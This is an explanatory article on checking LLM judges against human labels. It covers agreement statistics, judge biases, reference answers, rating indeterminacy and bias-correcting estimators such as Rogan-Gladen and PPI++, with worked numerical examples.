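| Cohen's kappa | | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Kendall's tau | | −1 | 1 |

Grader X is nearly always right about single outputs but reverses the ranking, because its few mistakes are on outputs from the better models. Grader Y makes mistakes equally often on all three models, so it ranks them correctly. Showing this takes a very large test, because with 1,000 outputs per model, chance alone would often reverse gaps of 0.8 points.

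In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed that a few unusually bad translation systems can inflate an automatic metric's correlation with human scores, because almost any metric can tell a terrible system from a good one. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of summarisation systems whose automatic scores were close, as they usually are when researchers claim an improvement. For those pairs, the correlation between human judgement and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, was near zero.

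A high tau over a mixed group of models may come from easy comparisons between strong and weak models. On NQ-Open in 2023, tau ranged from 0.23 for exact match to 0.79 for GPT-4 as the judge, over systems that differed widely in quality. Small groups are also a problem, because a grader that ranks three models at random gets the order right one time in six.

Zhao and colleagues' judge agreed with four other model judges on 84.7% to 92.8% of the 300 answers, and they take this as a sign that the choice of judge does not affect the ranking of memory systems. But agreement on single answers does not imply stable rankings, as Grader X shows. A direct test would have other judges re-score all the systems.

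They re-ran six memory systems with different underlying models and report that the order of the systems was preserved, but their figures show that only first place stayed the same throughout. Replacing Qwen3-32B with a smaller Qwen model reversed two of the 15 pairs of systems, for a Kendall's tau of 0.73. With GPT-5-mini, on a different set of questions, six pairs were reversed and tau was 0.20. These reversals are not evidence against the judge, because the answers and some of the questions changed too.

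### Model judges checked against people

In the *SciIntBench* audit of 1,000 responses, the two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the consensus of three people about as well as the people agreed with one another. Kappas between a judge and a single annotator ranged from 0.804 to 0.922, so checking against only one annotator could have made a judge look noticeably better or worse.

Meguimtsop and colleagues also compared the judges with each other on 20,548 responses and got a kappa of 0.942. That is higher than either judge's kappa with the human consensus (0.857 and 0.868), which could mean that the judges make some of the same mistakes. The gap is only suggestive, because the comparisons used different samples and kappa depends on the balance of labels.

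*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses a much smaller human check. The paper studies how a developer's standing instructions change a model's responses to safe and unsafe requests. A small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted about 2.4 million responses into six types without access to the requests. One person labelled 105 of the responses and agreed with the final automated label on 72 (68.6%), for a kappa of 0.564.

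Agreement varied widely by response type. The judge agreed with the person on 35 of the 38 responses that the person labelled compliance, 18 of 21 refusals and 14 of 15 requests for clarification. It agreed on only 5 of 27 cases of "safe help", in which a model declines the harmful part of a request and offers a safe alternative.

The human rater made some of the errors. In a later AI-assisted review, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that seven responses labelled "safe help" gave information without any visible refusal or limit, so they did not meet the paper's definition of that label. The rater had also labelled four responses as treating outside text as data rather than instructions, but none clearly did. Agreement figures based on a single rater cannot separate the judge's mistakes from the rater's.

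These errors matter less for the study's main conclusion, which depends only on whether a response is a refusal. The published counts imply that the person and the judge agreed on this for 87% to 90% of the responses they both graded, with a kappa between about 0.64 and 0.72. A larger weakness is that all 105 responses checked by a person came from three leading commercial models. No one checked the judge's grades for the ten open-weight models, which supplied more than 99% of the study's responses.

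Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran the judge with three differently worded prompts. The three versions agreed with one another (average kappa 0.747) more than the final labels agreed with the person. This consistency does not show that the judge is accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

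Judges tend to do worse on specialist work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grades differed substantially from human examiners' assessments on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), experts chose which of two answers they preferred. The judge agreed with them 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health, while the experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. If each answer wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is about 0.2 to 0.3 for the judge and 0.4 to 0.5 for the experts.

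### Length, familiar text and confident wrong answers

An average can also hide a consistent bias. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) lists two known biases, one based on the length of an answer and the other on the order in which the judge sees two answers. Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of order but not of length. Researchers can check for length bias by calculating specificity separately for short and long outputs. If a judge rejects 90% of short wrong answers but only 60% of long ones, it favours models that write long answers.

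Judges also tend to favour their own outputs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work linking this preference to the judge's familiarity with the text, so a judge may also favour another model that writes similarly. Meguimtsop and colleagues tested for this preference by comparing their two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A refusal is the better result on misconduct requests. GPT-5.5 recorded refusals 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did for responses from OpenAI's models, and 0.10 points more often for responses from Anthropic's.

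That difference is small and could matter only in a very close contest. But the test compares the judges with each other, so it would miss a bias they share. Human labels for each model's outputs could reveal such a bias.

Confident wrong answers are a bigger threat to benchmarks of correctness. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges often recognise right answers better than wrong ones, so their sensitivity is higher than their specificity. A judge that cannot solve a problem can rely on little except how plausible the answer looks. Wrong answers can look very plausible, as with the invented detail judged on NQ-Open.

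### Does a reference answer help?

Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested model judges on 1,200 human-labelled responses and a new set of finance questions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, reports that judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a human-written reference answer greatly improved their agreement with human annotators and reduced their preference for their own outputs. The quality of the reference mattered more than the strength of the judge. With a human-written reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more than the much stronger GPT-4o did with a model-written one.

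A judge can also write its own reference by solving the problem before grading. *Do Before You Judge* found that this improved grading when the judge's solution was right and worsened it when the solution was wrong, because the judge then marked down correct answers that differed from its own. A human-written reference avoids this problem. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question incorrectly could still grade other answers accurately when given the reference.

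But judges do not always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often did not grade by the false references when these conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. This could help when the answer key is wrong, since the judge might accept a correct answer that the key contradicts, but it is a problem when the key is right and the judge is mistaken. It also makes errors harder to trace, because the score depends on both the answer key and what the judge learned in training.

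A grader's agreement with people also depends on the type of question. A reference can mislead a judge when it is only one of several acceptable answers. On NQ-Open, questions with many right answers were among those where automatic judges most often rejected correct outputs.

### Is the judge as good as another person?

Kappa has no natural threshold for good agreement. A kappa of 0.6 may be poor for short factual answers but excellent for essays on which experts disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with a member of the human panel.

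The test needs at least three annotators. It leaves out each annotator in turn and measures, for each output, how closely the judge's mark and that person's mark match the marks of the remaining annotators. Whichever of the two is closer earns a point, and both earn one if they tie.

Suppose three experts label 50 outputs. In the comparison with the first expert, the judge earns 41 points (82%) and the expert earns 42 (84%). The test allows the judge to be slightly worse, by a margin ε, because it is cheaper and faster than a person. The judge beats the expert if its share of points exceeds the expert's share minus ε by more than chance would explain. With ε = 0.2, the threshold is 64%. The judge's 82% is about 2.2 standard errors above that, so it beats the expert. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 74%, and the judge does not beat the expert because its share is only one standard error higher.

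The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators after correcting for multiple tests. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, since replacing an expert saves more. The choice of margin can decide whether a judge passes, as the example shows. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, applied the test to twelve judge settings at two margins, using 50 answers that legal experts had labelled. The three experts' scores had pairwise correlations of 0.66 to 0.75, so a judge could differ considerably from one of them and still pass.

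This solves the problem in Abeliuk and colleagues' comparison, because the judge and the person are measured against the same target. But the result depends on the panel. A mediocre judge can pass if the annotators are careless, or if it makes the same mistake as most of them. The test also assesses judgments of single outputs, so a judge could pass it and still misrank models, as Grader X does. Passing also doesn't justify replacing human labels with the judge's marks in a significance test, since even a small bias can produce a false difference between two models.

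### Outputs with more than one defensible rating

All these measures assume that each output has one right rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when more than one rating is reasonable. Researchers usually make each rater choose one rating, even if the rater considers two reasonable. People and models may then choose differently, and the difference counts as an error by the model.

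Gupta and Tanwisuth's categories overlap. A response that declines part of a request and helps with the rest could count as a refusal, compliance or safe help, depending on which part has priority. One of the three judge prompts contained a different rule for such cases from the one the human rater followed.

Suppose 40 of 100 responses could reasonably be labeled either "refusal" or "safe help", and the other 60 have only one defensible label. People who must pick one label call all 40 refusals. Judge A also calls them refusals but gets 15 of the 60 clear cases wrong. Judge B calls all 40 safe help and gets every clear case right. Judge A agrees with people on 85% of the responses and Judge B on only 60%, so a researcher would choose Judge A, even though 15 of its labels are wrong and all of Judge B's are defensible.

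Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable and comparing the judge with that set. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. When they chose a judge by its agreement with raters who had to pick a single rating, it sometimes performed up to 31% worse than the judge their method selected.

Collecting sets of ratings takes more work, and raters who mark too many options as reasonable would make any judge look good. It also doesn't settle how to count ambiguous responses if the benchmark must report a single number, such as the share of responses that are refusals. In the example, Judge B's labels would put that share 40 points lower than the human labels would, although neither set contains a mistake on the ambiguous responses. A benchmark can add a rule for mixed responses and give it to both people and judges. Their labels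 would then agree more often, but the reported share would depend on the rule.

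## Correcting a score with a few hundred human labels

Human labels on a small random sample give an unbiased but noisy estimate of a model's accuracy. A judge's marks on thousands of outputs give a precise estimate that includes the judge's errors. Two statistical corrections combine the two estimates, using the human labels to measure the judge's errors and the judge's marks to reduce the noise.

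Suppose a model produces 2,200 outputs and a judge marks them all. People label a random 200.

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| **Judge: wrong** | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| **Total** | 150 | 50 | 200 |

On the other 2,000 outputs, the judge accepts 72%.

The model's estimated accuracy is 75.0% from the human labels alone, with a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. The judge's marks on the 2,000 outputs give 72.0%, with a standard error of 1.0 point. But the smaller standard error accounts only for random variation in which outputs were drawn. The judge accepted 140 of the 200 labelled outputs, while people accepted 150, so its score is probably about five points too low. Marking another 20,000 outputs would reduce the standard error but would not correct this bias.

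### Solving for the true accuracy

In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. It starts from the formula for measured accuracy, written here with sensitivity (1 − r) and specificity (1 − a):

m = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

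p̂ = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 132/150, or 0.88, and specificity is 42/50, or 0.84. The judge would therefore accept 16% of outputs if every one were wrong and 88% if every one were right. The numerator is the measured 72% minus that 16%, or 0.56. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 88% minus 16%, or 0.72. The corrected accuracy is 0.56/0.72, or 77.8%.

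The uncertainty has three sources: the sample of judge's marks, the estimate of specificity (from n₀ = 50 wrong outputs) and the estimate of sensitivity (from n₁ = 150 correct ones). With N = 2,000, the variance is approximately

[m(1 − m)/N + (1 − p̂)² × spec(1 − spec)/n₀ + p̂² × sens(1 − sens)/n₁] / J²

= (0.00010 + 0.00013 + 0.00043)/0.52 ≈ 0.00127

The standard error is the square root of that, or 3.6 points. The human labels alone have a standard error of 3.1 points, so using them without the judge would give a more precise estimate here.

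Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can mark an unlimited number of answers, both must be above about 85%. A judge at 90% on both helps only when the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

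### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, does not need the judge's error rates. It takes the mean automatic score and adds the mean difference between human and automatic marks in the labelled sample:

p̂ = (mean judge's mark on the N unlabelled outputs) + (mean of human mark − judge's mark on the n labelled outputs)

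The difference is +1 for the 18 outputs that the judge wrongly rejected, −1 for the eight that it wrongly accepted, and 0 for the rest. The mean is 10/200, or 5 points, and adding this to the judge's 72% gives a corrected accuracy of 77%. If the labelled outputs are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the correction cancels the judge's average error in expectation.

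Its variance is the sum of two parts:

Var(judge's marks)/N + Var(human − judge)/n = 0.2016/2,000 + 0.1275/200 ≈ 0.00074

The standard error is 2.7 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 254 labeled outputs, so the judge's 2,000 marks reduce the error about as much as 50 more human labels would.

The same estimate can be written another way. People accepted 75% of the labelled outputs, while the judge accepted 70% of those and 72% of the rest. PPI takes the human figure and adds the two-point difference between the judge's figures, as if the unlabelled outputs really were two points better. But some of that difference is only noise in the judge's marks. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies it by a weight, λ:

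p̂ = 0.75 + λ(0.72 − 0.70)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the best choice is the one with the smallest variance:

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)] = 0.135/(1.1 × 0.21) ≈ 0.58

That gives 76.2%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Matching that standard error with human labels alone would take about 345 of them. Tuning the weight nearly triples the gain from the same data.

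The Rogan-Gladen estimate also has this form. Fiedler shows that it sets λ to 1/J, which is 1.39 here, so it magnifies the two-point difference, whereas PPI++ shrinks it. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a much weaker judge, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 60%.

| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimate | Standard error | Standard error with the weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
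| Human labels alone | 0 | 75.0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 76.2% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| PPI | 1 | 77.0% | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.39 | 77.8% | 3.6 | 18 |

With the weak judge, J is only 0.2, so Rogan-Gladen multiplies every sampling error by five. Plain PPI also does worse than the human labels alone. PPI++ lowers the judge's weight to 0.14 and does about as well as the human labels alone.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds in general. In large samples, Rogan-Gladen always has a larger variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect, and for yes-or-no marks no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. With a judge at 60% on both measures, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

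For yes-or-no marks, PPI++ also needs no special software. People accepted 132 of the 140 labelled outputs that the judge accepted (94.3%) and 18 of the 60 it rejected (30%). The judge accepted 71.8% of all 2,200 outputs. Weighting the two human acceptance rates by the shares of outputs the judge accepted and rejected, as with the stratified sample earlier, gives 0.718 × 0.943 + 0.282 × 0.30, which is again 76.2%.

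### How many labels a judge can save

Adding automatic marks helps only up to a limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and automatic marks. With unlimited automatic marks, n human labels give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. In the example ρ² is 0.46, so 200 labels could never match more than about 372, and the first 2,000 automatic marks already provide most of that gain.

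A new model may be better than any available judge. Their main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model and a judge each answer 90 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and the judge marks the model by comparing their answers. The correction works best if they never err on the same question. The judge then rejects the model's ten wrong answers, but also ten right answers where the judge is mistaken, so half of its rejections are false. That makes ρ² 0.44, and each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels without the correction. If some of their mistakes coincide, the judge accepts those wrong answers and the correlation is lower.

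In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw the number of human labels needed fall by more than half, and only when the leading models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Without correction, a judge that grades by its own answers can rank better models lower. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets the same 80 right plus five more, and another gets the 80 plus ten. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a model agrees with it only by also being wrong, so the first model scores 95 and the better one scores 90. Dorner and colleagues produced a similar reversal on MMLU by having GPT-4, whose own answers were 84% correct, judge Claude Sonnet and a series of artificially improved versions of Sonnet.

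Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 per pair of models, as the human labels, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ contained the true win rate about 90% of the time, and their average width was 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervals from plain PPI were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and those from Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval from the judge's uncorrected marks never contained the true win rate.

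These judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The experiment is good evidence for using PPI++ over Rogan-Gladen, but it doesn't show that adding a judge improved on human votes alone for this task.

### Borrowing labels from another model

Labelling 200 outputs for every new model is expensive, so researchers would like to reuse old labels. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage here because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many outputs are correct. If both stay the same, the old estimates still work for a better or worse model. Lee and colleagues chose the method for this reason.

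Suppose the judge from the example marks a weaker model whose true accuracy is 30%. It accepts 37.6% of that model's outputs (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.16). Rogan-Gladen with the old labels gives the true 30%, from (0.376 − 0.16)/0.72. PPI adds the old five-point correction and gets 42.6%. PPI++ is the least accurate, at 56.1%, because it stays closest to the old model's 75%.

But judges often make different errors on different models, as Fiedler found on MMLU-Pro. Fiedler also used those data to test the corrections, comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B with that of Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimated gaps in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge. A positive gap means Gemma is more accurate.

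| Method | Maths (true gap +0.3) | Biology (true gap +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared set of labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

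The last two rows use twice as many labels as the second. In biology, the judge's raw marks favoured Qwen so strongly that they put the worse model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. When both models have the same assumed sensitivity and specificity, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Dividing −12.7 by 0.382, the J for Qwen's answers, gives −33. A shared correction can therefore widen the gap between two models but cannot reverse it when it has the wrong sign.

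Even PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead in biology, and its interval excludes the true gap. When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so the labelled questions may have favoured Gemma by chance. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to almost the same overestimate (+13.3), which fits that explanation.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference rules out sharing labels between models, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead that did not exist. Checking the difference also requires labels for both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

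Labelling a separate sample for each model also makes the comparison less precise. If two models' PPI++ scores come from independent samples and each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, the scores must differ by about 6.5 points before the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. Labelling the same questions for both models usually narrows the interval, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

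### False findings at high agreement

Many researchers check a judge on a small sample, report high agreement with people, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice in simulations. At the usual 5% level, a test should find a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists. On ratings from 1 to 5, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard measures such as weighted kappa. The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

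Random noise in a judge's scores makes its bias harder to detect. Suppose two groups of 500 essays are equally good, with a standard deviation of one point in the human scores, and a judge copies the human scores but adds 0.2 to every essay in the second group. The judge's scores have a 0.995 correlation with the human scores, and the false gap of 0.2 is 3.2 standard errors, which is highly significant. If the judge's scores also had random noise with a standard deviation of two points, the correlation would fall to 0.45 and the same gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. With enough essays, the gap would become significant for the noisy judge as well.

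For yes-or-no marks, a higher Cohen's kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false positive rate could still be about 37%. Dorner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion algebraically. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of outputs, the score it gives a model can be off by up to five points in either direction, so it is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than ten points.

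Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI++ to nine common significance tests. In one demonstration, an imaginary student builds a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The student adds rules for plainer writing and has a judge score the feedback out of 25 on 60 interviews, with and without the rules. The judge's scores show no clear difference. The feedback written with the rules scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to +0.98.

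The judge is biased towards long answers, and the rules make answers shorter. The student doesn't know this, but labels both versions of 15 randomly chosen interviews. Agreement with the judge looks good, at 0.83, but the corrected estimate puts the plain version ahead by 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). This changes the conclusion from "no effect" to "it helps", without the student having to identify the judge's bias.

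The scores in this demonstration are synthetic, and Arawjo set the length bias so that it almost cancelled a true improvement of 1.5 points. Across 60 random repetitions, the corrected estimate averaged 1.46. The verdict changed in only about 63% of the repetitions, so with 15 labels a student would often still miss the improvement.

A second demonstration uses real data: 860 essays on four topics by students in the United States who were learning English. Six judge models scored the essays, and their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low, which was enough to produce the significant difference.

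With the correction, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of the 30 essays. The corrected method and an analysis of the human labels alone each reported a false finding in 3.7% of these repeats, so using the judges did not reduce false findings here. But judges can help detect real differences. In simulations with three groups, the corrected tests detected on average nine percentage points more of the real differences than tests on the human labels alone.

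### Which outputs to label, and how many

Arawjo gives rules of thumb for deciding whether a judge is worth using. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and human labels, ρ², should be at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and makes each human label worth roughly one and a half. Below 0.2, the judge adds too little to justify its use. The judge in the worked example, with a ρ² of 0.46 and a kappa of 0.68, is just good enough. The gain is still modest in a small study. At a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 marks from the judge are worth about 47 human labels.

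The labelled outputs must be a random sample. If people in the worked example had labelled only the 60 outputs the judge rejected, and accepted 18 of them, the mean difference between human and judge would be 18/60, or 30 points. PPI would then put the model's accuracy at 72% + 30%, or 102%. Most departures from random sampling, such as labelling the shortest outputs first, cause errors that are harder to notice. A researcher who deliberately labels more rejections can still correct the score by weighting the accepted and rejected outputs.

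Researchers should not tune the judge's prompt on the same labels they use to correct its score. If they rewrite the prompt until the judge agrees with people on those 200 outputs, it will make fewer errors on them than on the other 2,000, and the correction will be too small. The correction will also be too small if annotators see the judge's verdict before labeling and are swayed by it.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition, and evalstats reports no corrected results below 15. PPI++ is guaranteed to be no worse than human labels alone only when the sample is large, because a few labels give a poor estimate of the weight. A judge like the one in the example disagrees with people on 13% of outputs, so a sample of 15 contains about two disagreements on average, and one time in eight it contains none. With no disagreements in the sample, PPI would neither correct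 for the judge's errors nor add any uncertainty for them. Arawjo suggests adding two invented outputs to the labelled sample for each condition, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, and disclosing this.

Rogan-Gladen needs more labels because it estimates specificity from wrong outputs, and a random sample from a strong model contains few of them. It can also give impossible estimates. If the judge in the example accepted 90% of a model's outputs, the formula would give an accuracy of 103%.

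*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for very small samples. It uses the labelled outputs to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the accuracy that best fits all the marks while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This can introduce a small bias, but it stops a few unlucky labels from producing an absurd result. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, which makes a typical error only about 5% smaller. Separating outputs by the judge's confidence increased the reduction in mean squared error to as much as 30%.

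Judges are more reliable on some outputs than on others, but PPI++ gives all their marks the same weight. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, argue that this is one reason its gains are often small. They use a model's predictions only in the region where those predictions are informative, and apply the same filter to labelled and unlabelled cases to keep the estimate unbiased. In their simplest example, the errors in one half of the data cancel the useful signal in the other, so PPI++ gives the predictions no weight. Using predictions only from the better half reduces the variance by up to 16%. Similarly, if a judge grades short answers well and long ones almost at random, this method would use its marks only on the short answers.

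### Showing that a model passes a threshold

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the failure rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. In the worked example, the judge flags 84% of wrong outputs and 12% of correct ones. If the limit is 25%, the judge would flag 0.25 × 84% + 0.75 × 12% = 30% of the outputs of a model at that limit.

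The judge flagged 28% of the 2,000 outputs, which is above the original limit but below the converted one. To be 95% confident that the model is within the limit, the evaluators also have to allow for sampling error. If they knew the judge's error rates exactly, the model would pass with any flagged share below 28.3%. Because they estimated those rates from 200 labels, the flagged share must be below 25.7%, so the model does not pass.

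Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap" and found that every practical method they tested has it, including PPI. PPI was better at recognising models that were truly within the limit, but Feng and colleagues prefer their own test because it reports the judge's two error rates, which helps evaluators choose a better judge.

### Search rankings

Search benchmarks need one more step, because people label individual documents but scores are calculated per query. Precision@4, for example, is the share of a query's top four results that are relevant. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) has the judge give each of the four documents a probability of being relevant, then computes the query's expected score over all 16 possible combinations of relevant and irrelevant documents. For Precision@4, this is the average of the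 four probabilities. Each query then has an automatic score, and the labelled queries also have a human score, so PPI++ works as before.

On ESCI, a benchmark of shopping searches, 30 human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries, which cost $946, reduced it to 3.50, the same effect as labelling about 18 more queries by hand. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 for $79, equivalent to labelling about ten more. Judging 3,000 queries gave almost the same precision as judging 60,000, so most of the spending was unnecessary.

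Divekar, who works at Amazon, also used the method to choose between three versions of a working search system, using 8,400 judgements by a model and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. A live test with customers ranked the versions in the same order, and the winner raised daily sales by about 4%. This match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the method because there were only three versions.
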